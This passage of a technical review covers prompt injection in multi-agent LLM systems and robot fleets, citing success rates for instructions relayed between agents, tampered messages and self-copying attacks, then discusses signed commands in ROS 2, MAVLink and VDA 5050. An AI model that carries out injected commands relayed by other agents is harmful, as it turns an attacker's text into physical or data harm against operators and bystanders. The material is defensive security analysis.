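Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, sent the same malicious command to 18 models by three routes. Seventeen models ran it when it came from a user, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, refused the command in the document but ran it when another agent sent it.

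These counts exaggerate how often the attacks worked, because a single success in up to 18 attempts made a model "vulnerable". A model that obeyed only 10% of the time would have qualified with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

A fairer comparison uses the best wording for each route. Commands sent through another agent then succeeded with all 18 models, and those placed in a document succeeded with 14. Other differences between the routes could partly explain the remaining gap. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the first agent sent. It also received the command without the pressure tactics that surrounded it in the document, so the model had fewer signs that anything was wrong.

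This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem in which the requests are made in natural language. The document's author has no permission to run programs on the computer, but the agent that reads the document is allowed to ask for help from another agent that has the necessary tool. The second agent receives the request from a legitimate sender, and the request need not mention the document. Triedman and colleagues compare this to laundering.

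However, agents are not always more vulnerable to messages from other agents than to documents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Injection succeeded 31% of the time through messages between agents and 43% of the time through documents and other tool outputs. The difference from Lupinacci and colleagues' result may come from the agents' jobs, since an agent that checks or combines findings has more reason to question a message than one that only runs commands.

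A robot's designer could tell its model to treat other robots' messages as reports to consider, and to accept orders only from the dispatcher. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it isn't enough. In Paul and Nandy's tests, four of the six agents could still be made to act outside their permitted roles despite instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

### Altering messages on the way

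Another attacker might control none of the agents but could read and change the messages sent to one of them. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) used an outside language model as this attacker, and it adjusted its approach as it read the conversation. In their main tests, all the agents used GPT-4o, and the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time for every task and network shape.

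The injection worked best when the change didn't conflict with the team's task. Adding an unwanted function to a program succeeded at least 73% of the time, while changing the answer to a science question succeeded as little as 41% of the time. Similarly, the kitchen robots could break a mug and still put all the food in the fridge.

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which agents with job titles write software together. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time, whichever agent's messages they altered. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase. There, the attack never succeeded through the chief executive or product officer, but it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the technology officer and the programmer, the only two of these four roles that take part in coding.

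The same restriction could help robots. If a message about an aisle can contain only a location, a time, and "clear" or "blocked", an attacker can't use it to request something unrelated. The attacker could still cause a collision by changing "blocked" to "clear", so the robots would also need a way to detect altered messages.

### Which robots can reach which

The shape of a network determines how far one compromised robot's messages can travel. For ten robots, the possibilities are:

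| Network and compromised robot | Robots reached directly | Robots reached if others pass the message on |
|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator: the coordinator | 9 | 9 |
| Central coordinator: any other robot | 1 | 9 |
| One-way chain: the first robot | 1 | 9 |
| One-way chain: the last robot | 0 | 0 |
| All-to-all: any robot | 9 | 9 |

If each robot had an 80% chance of passing on a hostile instruction, the instruction would have a 64% chance (0.8²) of getting from one outer robot through the coordinator to another, but only about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of getting from the first robot to the last in a chain of ten. *BlindGuard* (2025) likewise describes spread along a chain as sequential and relatively slow, and a compromised central agent as high risk because it can broadcast to all the others.

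*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) measured the effect with six agents and six families of models. After ten rounds, the attack succeeded 65% of the time with the attacker at the centre, 33% in an all-to-all network, and 24% with the attacker on an outer agent. An attacker who was equally likely to control any of the six agents in the centralised network would therefore succeed

(65% + 5 × 24%) / 6 ≈ 31%

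of the time, about the same as in the all-to-all network. A central coordinator doesn't remove much risk on average, but concentrates it in one machine, which is easier to protect.

Results from He et al. seem to contradict the idea that chains are safer. When they tried to change the answers that AutoGen agents gave to biology questions, the attack succeeded 93% of the time in a chain, 44% in an all-to-all network and 41% in a tree, where pairs of agents report to a parent. But they measured control of the final answer, not how many agents followed the attacker. Their chain had only three agents, and no other agent could correct the last one. The attacked agent's position mattered as much as the network's shape. Attacking the last speaker in the all-to-all network, instead of the second, raised the success rate from 44% to 95%.

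Earlier studies cited in *Topology Matters* (2025) found that densely connected networks were particularly vulnerable. When every agent can contact every other agent, an attacker has more paths, but other agents can also object. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the agents can recognise the attack.

The task can change the ranking too. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied a malicious user who openly asks for something harmful, so their results are only indirect evidence about injection. With GPT-4o, teams completed the following shares of harmful tasks:

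| Task | One agent | Central coordinator | Chain | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Writing code | 9% | 18% | 43% | 21% |
| Using a desktop computer | 5% | 9% | 16% | 14% |

Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialist agents under a coordinator each receive a harmless-looking piece of a harmful job, while agents in an all-to-all network see the whole goal and can refuse it. Similarly, a forklift that receives only an order to open the loading door cannot tell whether the order is part of a harmful job.

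Huang, Liu and colleagues' simulated warehouse patrol, the closest evidence involving robots, favours a central planner over direct messages. A sensible fleet design would use a coordinator that never reads signs or listens to strangers. The other robots would send each other only a few fixed messages, such as a request to stop. This design would be slower than direct messaging, and the whole fleet would depend on one machine.

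### Have success rates fallen?

Most of the success rates for attacks between agents come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they describe past systems more than current ones. Rates measured in 2026 are lower for some models but vary widely. For single agents that read hostile content, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports attack success rates of 66% for GPT-5.2, 58% for GPT-5.4 and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

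A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) produced much lower figures. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include people's early experiments, and an attack counted as a success only if it also left no trace in the agent's final reply. At a 0.5% success rate, 500 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated readings of one sign by similar robots would not be independent, but an attacker could keep changing the sign.

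There is less evidence on whether newer systems still pass injections to one another. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-copying attack on a widely used type of agent system, tested in an isolated network. The attack spread up to five steps without further help from the attacker, and one of its routes succeeded 82% of the time. It weakened as it spread, mainly because the models reworded the text they passed on. This is strong evidence that such attacks had not disappeared by March 2026.

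Agents from different developers increasingly communicate through shared protocols such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains that each agent publishes a card listing its abilities, and a client agent can send it a task and receive the result. A2A supports authentication, but authentication doesn't show whether a task came from text on a web page. *A2ABreak* (September 2026) found that the protocol's security had received almost no systematic analysis.

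*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether an attacker could make a team of agents reveal sensitive information in a small test over A2A. One prompt failed in all five trials when sent once, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. In a separate group chat, one agent gave away a secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. Five trials are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the results suggest that agents should limit repeated requests.

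Fixed tests can also make models look safer than they are. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* used teams of attacking agents that shared notes on what worked, and concluded that frontier models might remain vulnerable as attacks improve along with them. The best models seem to resist ordinary injections much better than their predecessors, but it is too early to say the same of attacks between agents, because none of these 2026 studies reran Lee and Tiwari's or Triedman and colleagues' attacks on newer models.

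Defences around the model can reduce the risk further, but they have drawbacks. Paul and Nandy combined signed messages, filters, restricted tools and monitoring. This cut the overall attack success rate from 31% to 4%, though on 2024 models and with a fixed set of attacks. They credit signing with most of the reduction in attacks between agents. This is surprising, because an agent that has followed a hostile document would sign its own harmful message with a valid key. The record of earlier contributors attached to each message may explain much of the effect.

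*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts a stricter defence, CaMeL, to teams of agents. CaMeL fixes the plan from the user's request before a model reads any untrusted material. In one set of tasks, the defence lowered the share completed from 81% to 48% with GPT-4.1, from 88% to 80% with GPT-5.5, and from 88% to 68% with Claude Fable 5, so the drop doesn't shrink with every newer model. For robots, a fixed plan would suit a routine delivery better than a search through a crowded building.

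### What changes when the agents are robots

Robots need to check messages before acting on them, because a collision cannot be undone the way a deleted file can often be restored from a backup. These checks can be quick enough. Paul and Nandy's signing and filtering added about 15 milliseconds per message, in which time a forklift moving at 2 metres per second would travel 3 centimetres. Consulting a language model can take far longer, so a stop request should go straight to the controller.

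Robots may also have an advantage in their limited lists of actions, because an injected sentence has no physical effect unless the robot's software can turn it into a command the robot can execute. Nagaraja and colleagues counted attempted and completed actions separately because a failed conversion can act as an accidental defence. Deliberately keeping the list of actions short is a more dependable defence.

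Tests by Lupinacci and colleagues show how narrow the list needs to be. The researchers gave three models a tool meant only to check a network address. When another agent sent a request with a malicious command attached, the models used the address and ignored the rest. But when the tool had an option for running other programs, all three ran the attacker's command. For a robot, "go to bay 2, 3 or 4" is a narrow skill, but "run this movement script" could be as dangerous as full access to the computer.

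Fixed message formats should also make self-copying attacks much harder, but they don't stop false reports. A compromised robot can still report that an aisle is clear when a person is standing in it, and the next robot can then make a dangerous choice without receiving any hostile instruction.

Robots have another advantage here because they can often check a report with their own sensors. A forklift told that an aisle is clear can scan it before entering, and should rely on its own scanner if the two conflict. This works less well for things it can't sense, such as which bay the dispatcher chose or whether a supervisor has closed a distant door.

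A mixed fleet may also use different models, so text that fools a courier's robot might fail on a forklift. That would slow an attack but probably not stop it, since the competition's organisers found attack strategies that worked across several model families.

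## Signed commands in robot networks

A digital signature shows whose key produced a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The sender computes the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This check is simpler than filtering for hostile wording, which requires judging what a message means. Signed radio commands would have stopped strangers from steering Unitree's G1, but they would not have helped in the simulated kitchen, where the harmful orders came from the robots' own planner.

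### Five messages to a forklift

Suppose a cleaning robot finds a wet floor and asks a forklift to keep away. The request has seven fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | Cleaning robot 4 |
| Recipient | Forklift 2 |
| Action | Keep out |
| Area | Aisle 6 |
| Expiry time | 10:15:00 |
| Counter | 118 |
| Signature | Computed from all the other fields with cleaning robot 4's private key |

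The forklift holds the cleaning robot's public key and a list of permissions from the site's operator, which allows the robot to close aisles 5 to 8 and do nothing else. The forklift also stores the highest counter value it has accepted from the robot, currently 117. It checks a command's signature first, because anyone could have made up the other fields.

Five messages arrive before 10:15:

| Message | Valid signature | Right recipient | In time | New counter | Permitted | Result |
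|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Obey |
| The same request, replayed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| A request meant for forklift 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| A request to open the loading door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| A false request from the hijacked robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Obey |

The forklift rejects the replay because it has already accepted number 118. The expiry time guards against an attacker who blocks a message and delivers it an hour later. The counter would still be new, but the forklift would reject the message because it had expired.

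The request for forklift 5 is also genuine, but the attacker sent it to the wrong machine. The attacker can't change the recipient's name without invalidating the signature. The cleaning robot sent the request to open the door, perhaps because its planner followed instructions on a sign, but the forklift can confirm the sender and still refuse.

By the time of the last message, an attacker controls the cleaning robot's software. The robot sends the forklift a request to keep out of aisle 7, although the floor there is dry. It signs the request with its own key and has permission to close that aisle, so the message passes every check. No signature scheme can detect this, because the message is false but otherwise valid. The attacker still can't open the loading door, and the operator can limit the damage further, for instance by letting each robot close only one aisle at a time for at most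 ten minutes.

### Certificates and permissions in ROS 2

Most of these checks are available in ROS 2. By default it sends messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industry standard with a security extension, DDS Security. SROS2 (Secure ROS 2) is the set of tools for switching that extension on.

The operator first creates a certificate authority, a key that vouches for other keys. According to ROS 2's documentation, each enclave (a part of the system with its own security policy) then receives a private key and a certificate. The certificate, signed by the authority, links the enclave's public key to a name. A signed permission file lists the topics the enclave may publish or receive, and a signed governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether to encrypt messages.

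*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, Smereka and colleagues, 2018) describes the three-message handshake that two programs complete before communicating. The programs exchange certificates and fresh random numbers, sign their replies, and agree on a shared secret. The random numbers prevent an attacker from replaying an old handshake. The programs then encrypt their messages with keys derived from the secret and attach a short authentication code to each, which is much quicker than digitally signing every message. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), the encryption also keeps outsiders from replaying data into the network.

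In the forklift example, SROS2 would therefore check the sender and reject the replay, but it would enforce only part of the permissions. A permission file can let the cleaning robot publish on a topic for aisle closures. It can limit the robot to aisles 5 to 8 only if the operator creates a separate topic for each aisle. Otherwise, the forklift's own program would have to check the aisle number.

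### Two defaults that leave robots open

Security in ROS 2 is off by default, even if all the necessary files are present. Once security is turned on, a program with a faulty security configuration still starts, but without protection, unless the operator has also chosen strict enforcement. This is convenient for developers, but on a working site a misplaced file could leave a robot sending unprotected messages without anybody noticing. Strict enforcement would keep the program from starting, which is a nuisance but much easier to notice.

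*RIPA* describes unsecured ROS 2 as the common configuration in practice. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives a plausible reason: the configuration and certificates are so burdensome that teams often use no security at all.

*SROS2* (2022), by the tools' developers, describes how the tools can remove some of the work by observing a running system and listing the permissions each part needs. But the list reflects only what happened during the observation. If an engineer was servicing a robot at the time, it may include maintenance commands that the robot shouldn't normally accept. If nothing went wrong, it may omit a message that robots send only in an emergency.

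Changing the middleware, the software that carries the messages, can also leave the robots' messages unprotected. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* that ROS 2 has officially supported Zenoh, an alternative to DDS, since 2025. An operator who switches to Zenoh shouldn't assume that files written for DDS Security still protect the robots.

### The cost in speed

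Developers sometimes leave security off because they expect it to slow the robot down. The thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) measured the delay over a million messages. DDS Security raised the mean delay to 1.55 times what it was without any protection. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two points, raised it to 3.06 times, and using both raised it to 4.19 times.

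These ratios matter little for most commands because the added delay is small. If an unprotected message takes 1 millisecond (a hypothetical figure), DDS Security adds about half a millisecond. A forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels about 1 millimetre in that time. The delay could matter more in a control loop that adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second.

Kim and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in 2018, with the VPN faster than SROS2. SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some cases and cut wireless throughput by nearly half, and the delay grew with message size. They ran an early version of ROS 2 on virtual machines, so the newer figures are probably a better guide. Still, the conflicting results suggest that an operator should measure delay and throughput on the actual robots, especially for camera video, where problems are most likely.

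### Flaws in SROS2 and their repair

In 2022, *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, described four weaknesses that correct configuration did not prevent. The attacker already controls one robot in the fleet, as in the last of the forklift's messages, but here the robot can also exceed its permissions.

Two of the weaknesses let a robot keep permissions that the operator had withdrawn. SROS2 replaced old permission files without cancelling them, so their signatures remained valid and a hijacked robot could keep using them. New permissions also took effect only when the affected program restarted, so a robot could keep its old ones by not restarting it.

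Deng and colleagues tested two attacks in a simulator. In a model airport, a cleaning robot received access to a new zone with each job and kept its access to all earlier zones, including their automatic doors. It then closed a door to block other robots. On a model campus, a hijacked robot sent false positions in another robot's name. The control station planned that robot's route from the wrong starting point, and the robot followed the route into an obstacle.

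They repeated the attacks on three physical TurtleBot3 robots running a warehouse program. With the victim's obstacle avoidance off, false positions made it crash into walls and other robots. With obstacle avoidance on, it stopped working because its sensor readings conflicted with its orders. Stopping was a much better outcome than crashing, and obstacle avoidance does not rely on signatures.

The other two weaknesses leaked information. SROS2's default settings encrypted the contents of messages but did not hide which programs were communicating. In a simulated clinic, this was enough to work out where other robots were and what they were doing. Many permission files in official example projects also listed the permissions of other robots.

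The first fix from ROS 2's maintainers was a documented way to revoke certificates by hand. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* reports that since the 2022 release called Humble, an enclave can include a revocation list, which names certificates that robots should no longer trust. Whenever permissions change, the operator still has to revoke the old credentials and get the list to every robot.

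Cutting off a robot that is already connected is harder. RTI, a company that sells DDS software, added dynamic renewal and revocation of certificates in version 7.3.0 of its security plugins. A draft of the next DDS Security standard, described in OMG's *DDS-SECURITY 1.3b1 RTF*, also adds checks on whether a certificate is still valid. (OMG is the body that maintains the standard.)

Deng and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully fix the two permission flaws, because an owner can't constantly watch every robot over an unreliable network. This seems too pessimistic. A hijacked robot may ignore a revocation, but its neighbours can still reject its messages.

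In outline, their own defence has each sender sign every message and encrypt it separately for each permitted recipient, while each recipient keeps a list of permitted senders. This makes an old permission file useless. The defence stopped the attacks on the physical robots and added about 4 milliseconds per message. But processor use rose from 42.5% to 62.9% during navigation and from 45.2% to 72.3% during exploration, whereas SROS2 alone had not changed it significantly. That is a large increase for a small robot that also has to process camera images.

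The checks themselves can also contain mistakes. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20250211175* (2025) describes a flaw in Fast DDS, a widely used version of DDS, that made it accept permissions from an authority whose certificate had expired. A patch is available.

### Signed messages for drones

Many drones exchange messages with their ground stations using the MAVLink protocol. Version 2 added optional signing, which is simpler than SROS2 because both ends of a link store the same 32-byte secret key instead of using certificates.

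MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the signature as

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key, message, link number, timestamp).

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit number. The sender applies it to the command together with a secret key, so nobody without the key can predict the result. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the two results. Keeping only 48 bits of the result saves space on slow radio links.

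The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message, so it serves as both the counter and the clock. A receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is older than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own timestamp.

An attacker without the key could try random signatures. There are 2⁴⁸ possibilities, so each guess has a chance of

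1 / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 1 in 281 trillion.

At 1,000 guesses a second, the attacker would need about 8,900 years on average to forge one message. Trying this on 1,000 drones at once would reduce the average to about nine years, but only one of them would accept the forged message. Even a shortened signature is therefore a far stricter check than speaker verification.

A badly chosen key is a more realistic danger. MAVLink lets an operator create the key from a typed phrase. An attacker with one recorded signed message can test likely phrases without contacting the drone, and modern hardware can test billions a second. A randomly generated key avoids this problem. MAVLink's documentation also recommends removing signatures from saved logs so that attackers can't collect them.

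Timekeeping is also a weak point because a drone may not know the time when it starts. MAVLink therefore recommends saving the latest timestamp about once a minute, but the autopilot software PX4 saves it only when an owner installs a key or shuts the drone down properly. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, most people just pull out the battery. After a restart, a recorded message could then look new until the drone learns the correct time.

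PX4 leaves message signing off by default, and turning it on has no effect until the owner installs a key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) rates the lack of default authentication in MAVLink at 9.8 out of 10 for severity, because an unsigned message can open a command shell on the drone. It also states that a drone with signing enabled rejects unsigned messages. PX4's documentation lists exceptions, including collision warnings and reports of nearby aircraft, which may come from equipment that can't sign. The exceptions are reasonable, but a forged warning might make a drone change course.

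### Why a shared key cannot tell robots apart

If every drone in a fleet has the same key, a valid signature shows only that some holder of the key produced the message. Drone 7, for example, could name drone 3 as the sender of a message and use the shared key to compute the same signature drone 3 would have computed. The receiver could not tell the difference, and drone 7 could forge messages from the ground station in the same way.

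One captured drone then exposes the whole fleet, much as the keys from one Unitree robot worked on all the others. Replacing the key also takes a lot of work, because PX4 accepts a new one only over a USB cable. This stops an attacker from changing the key remotely, but if one drone in a fleet of 50 were captured, somebody would have to plug in each of the other 49.

Giving each drone its own key for talking to the ground station requires 50 keys. MAVLink's protocol permits this, although its standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link. If every drone also talks directly to every other, each pair needs its own key, which comes to

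50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 keys.

Public-key signatures need only one key pair per drone, because everyone can check a signature without being able to produce it. But a common type takes 64 bytes, compared with 6 for MAVLink's signatures, which is a lot on a slow radio link.

SROS2 can have the same problem despite its certificates. *ROS 2 Security Enclaves* (White and Arguedas, 2020) explains that an operator can assign an enclave to one process, one robot or a whole swarm. A swarm-wide enclave is easy to set up, but all its members share one identity. Identifying which robot sent a command requires at least one enclave per robot.

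### VDA 5050 and Open-RMF

Two widely used systems for mixed fleets leave much of this to the operator. VDA 5050 is an interface that lets one control system run mobile robots from different makers. The German car industry association VDA developed it with the machinery association VDMA and announced the current version, 3.0, in April (VDA, 2026).

A VDA 5050 order identifies the recipient by its maker and serial number, and includes a message number and a timestamp. These correspond to several fields of the forklift's request, but the order has no signature. The messages travel through a broker using MQTT, a general protocol for connected devices. Solace's *Security (non-normative)*, which reproduces the security chapter of the MQTT standard, leaves the choice of authentication and authorization to whoever builds the system. HiveMQ's *Reference architecture for VDA5050* likewise notes that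 VDA 5050 defines message formats but doesn't explain how to build a system around them. This is correct, though HiveMQ sells brokers and so has a commercial interest in the gap.

Two warehouses can both use VDA 5050 correctly even if one has a certificate for every robot and the other accepts orders from any device on its network. The operator has to set rules on the broker so that only the control system can publish orders and each robot can read only its own. The Shark vacuums lacked such a rule. Even with good rules, the robots have to rely on the broker, because orders carry no signature from the control system that the robots could check.

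Open-RMF is open-source software that coordinates fleets that already have their own control systems, and manages shared doors and lifts. It runs on ROS 2, so an operator can protect it with SROS2, but has to switch this on and write the permission files. Copying them from an example is risky. Deng and colleagues found files with too much information in several projects, including Open-RMF's demonstration project, though it may have changed since 2022.

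Each maker's fleet normally joins Open-RMF through a program called a fleet adapter. SROS2 can confirm that a message came from the courier firm's adapter, but not which of the firm's robots triggered it. That is enough for reserving a lift, but the site depends on the courier firm to exclude a single compromised robot.

| | SROS2 | MAVLink 2 signing | VDA 5050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the sender | Certificate for each enclave | Anyone with the shared key | Left to the broker |
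| Protection against replay | Yes | Yes, by timestamp | Depends on the connection |
| Permissions | By topic | None | Left to the broker |
| Initial setting | Off | Off in PX4 | Not specified |

### Looking after the keys

A site with robots from several makers has to decide which certificates to trust. If it fully trusted every maker's certificate authority, an attacker who broke into one of them could issue certificates for fake robots with any name and permissions. It is safer for the site to run its own authority and give each visiting robot a certificate for that visit. For example, a courier's robot might get a certificate that expires at 6 p.m. and only lets it request that the loading door be opened.

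The private key should be in a secure chip that produces signatures but never releases the key. PX4 keeps its key on a memory card, where anyone who removes the card can read it. Attackers can also steal keys through software. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes a tampered SROS2 installation package that copied a robot's credentials, which let the attacker send false messages that passed authentication. A secure chip would have kept the key from leaving the robot, but hostile software on the robot could still use the chip to sign false messages. That is a more limited problem than a stolen key, because the attacker can sign messages only through the hijacked robot. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, recommends signed packages and secure update channels, which make it harder to get such software onto the robot.

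When a robot is lost or compromised, the operator has to revoke its certificate, but a revocation list can't reach a robot that is offline. Certificates that expire quickly limit the damage. If they last 24 hours, a stolen key works for at most a day, even against robots that never received the list.

Robots can't renew short-lived certificates when the connection to the certificate authority fails. During a 60-hour weekend outage, every robot with a 24-hour certificate would lose its right to give orders by the end of the first day. An authority on the site's own network would keep working if the site lost only its internet connection. The operator could also let certificates for routine deliveries last a week and limit those for opening doors or changing speed limits to a few hours.

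Robots that work offline also need a reliable clock and a counter that survives a restart. Without a clock, a robot can't tell whether a certificate or a command has expired. If it loses the counter, it may accept an old command again. A robot that has lost both should request a new handshake before it accepts any command to move.

### Stopping without a valid signature

Unlike other commands, an emergency stop should be obeyed even when the robot can't verify its signature, because rejecting a genuine stop over an expired certificate could injure someone. The stop button on a robot should therefore work through its own circuit, without relying on a certificate, network or language model.

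Stopping a robot from a distance is harder. VDA 5050 has a pause command, but it is an ordinary message and fails if the broker is down. A more dependable method is to let the robot move only while it keeps receiving a signed signal that all is well. If the signal stops or its signature is invalid, the robot stops, so an authentication failure has a safe result. The permitted gap between signals has to be short, because a robot moving at 2 metres per second that waits half a second travels a metre before it starts to brake.

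The drawback is that anyone can halt the fleet by jamming the radio, and anyone within reach of a stop button can press it. A site can tolerate this if stops cause little disruption and restarts require an authenticated order, preferably from a person who has looked at the robot.

Stopping is not always safe, however. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a forklift that brakes hard may drop its load. The designer of such a machine has to choose a safe response, such as landing or slowing gradually, and make sure it works without a connection.

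### What EU law will require

Two EU laws turn some of these choices into duties for manufacturers. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with software and a data connection. Its reporting duties are due to start on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties on 11 December 2027.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a hostile command is a safety problem. Connecting another device to a machine, or letting a remote device communicate with it, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Where the risks justify it, control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create such a situation. The manufacturer must also protect safety-critical software against corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. The emergency stop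 must be available at all times, in every operating mode. The regulation doesn't prescribe signatures or certificates, so a manufacturer could comply in other ways, such as with a safety controller that no network message can override.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to the forklift example. Manufacturers must prevent unauthorised access through measures such as authentication, and must protect commands against unauthorised changes. They must also supply products in a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. After December 2027, a company will probably find it hard to justify selling an ordinary ROS 2 robot with security switched off.

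Manufacturers also have to handle security flaws for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for less time. If they learn that someone is actively exploiting a flaw, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A flaw that a researcher reports privately, with no sign of an attack, doesn't trigger this duty.

The reporting duty covers robots already on the market, but the security requirements don't apply to a robot sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it later. Warehouses will therefore contain older, less protected robots for years.

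Both laws apply mainly to the companies that make and sell robots, and much less to the operator who decides which commands each robot may send to the others. Every robot in a mixed fleet could comply even if the operator's permission list let a cleaning robot open the loading door. Under the Machinery Regulation, machines that work together as an integral whole count as a single machine, with a manufacturer responsible for all of it. It is less clear whether this would cover robots that have different owners but share a building and a control system.

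## Tracking where an instruction came from

A signature doesn't help when an uncompromised robot passes on a bad instruction. Suppose a cleaning robot reads "leave loads at bay 7" on a sign, or hears a stranger say it, and mistakes it for a site rule. If the robot sends the rule to a forklift, the forklift receives a properly signed message and can't tell where the rule originated.

### What a record of origin would contain

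A short record, sent along with the rule, would be enough for the forklift to notice:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Content | Leave loads at bay 7 |
| First source | Text in a camera image |
| Verified author | None |
| Passed through | Cleaning robot 4's text reader, then its planner |
| Changes on the way | Planner reworded the text |
| Signed by | Cleaning robot 4 |

The forklift could then follow a fixed rule that words without a verified author never change a delivery. It could still forward the notice to the dispatcher, who would know whether the site had closed the other bays.

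Ordinary software at the camera has to record the first source. If the planner did this, a planner that had followed the notice might also name the dispatcher as the notice's author. Each robot that passes the rule on should add an entry and sign the whole record, so that nobody can alter earlier entries unnoticed. A compromised robot could still discard the record and send the rule as its own. The forklift should therefore treat the origin of a rule with no record as unknown, instead of assuming the last sender wrote it.

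### Who asked, and within what limits

A genuine order may also pass through several machines, and the last one needs a way to check whether an authorized person approved it. A delegation record lists who asked for an action, who or what is acting on that person's behalf, and within what limits. For example, if a shift supervisor wants a parcel from the battery-charging area, which is closed to most robots, the record might name the supervisor, the dispatch system, courier robot 3, one door and an expiry time of 10:15.

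A record of where an instruction came from would solve Hardy's confused deputy problem for doors. If a courier robot asks a forklift to open a door, the door's controller can check the courier's permissions instead of the forklift's.

The limits should only ever shrink along the way. If Rᵢ is the set of actions that the i-th machine in the chain may take under the order, then

Rᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Rᵢ.

If the supervisor lets the dispatch system open doors 3 and 4, and the dispatch system passes on permission for door 3 only, no later machine can restore permission for door 4.

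Software companies already have some of the tools this requires. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for issuing tokens, which are digital passes that state what the holder may do. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, lists short-lived, narrow tokens for a named recipient among what companies can use today. A newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detailed permissions, such as access to one door for ten minutes. Another, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry permissions along a chain of agents and narrow them at each step, but NIST describes it as still developing.

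The post also criticises two common shortcuts. People often give an agent their own password. If the courier robot used the supervisor's login, the door's log would show that the supervisor had opened it. Developers also give agents long-lived tokens that work for anyone who holds them, so a token copied from a robot would also work from a stranger's phone. An existing standard prevents this by tying the token to a key that the sender must prove it has. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

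A delegation record shows that a robot was allowed to act, but not what prompted it. A courier robot with a valid pass for door 3 might open the door at the wrong moment because it read an instruction on a sign. The fleet therefore also needs a record of where each instruction came from.

### Agent2Agent and NIST

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents from different developers, covers a small part of this. Google donated it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Version 1.0 lets a developer sign an agent's card, the public description of its abilities and address. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, someone who altered an unsigned card could send a client's messages to another computer or remove the login requirement.

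Signing is optional, however, so a robot can't count on receiving a signed card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, says that developers may sign cards and that clients should verify any signature they find. The client also has to decide whose signatures to accept. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that two of the protocol's software kits include code for signing and checking cards, but in AG2 a developer has to switch on each separately. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a "trimmed version" of the card that has no signature field.

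A signed card would show the courier robot that a partner firm had published its robot's description, but not who had asked for a particular task. *A2A Protocol*, an anonymous reference site, states that version 1.0 has no mechanism for delegation across several agents and no section on replay. If that is right, a fleet's operator would have to handle both.

In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents should handle authority that they use on somebody's behalf. They also proposed tracking the origin of users' prompts and other input data, so that a system could take it into account before an agent acts. This is close to what the forklift needs, but the first stage covers agents inside one organisation and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That would probably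 exclude many of the robots that visit a shared warehouse.

The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). This announcement of a conference talk on 10 November still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments and asks for more on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", to mean AI.) NIST has also published design principles, which Booth (2026) introduced in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

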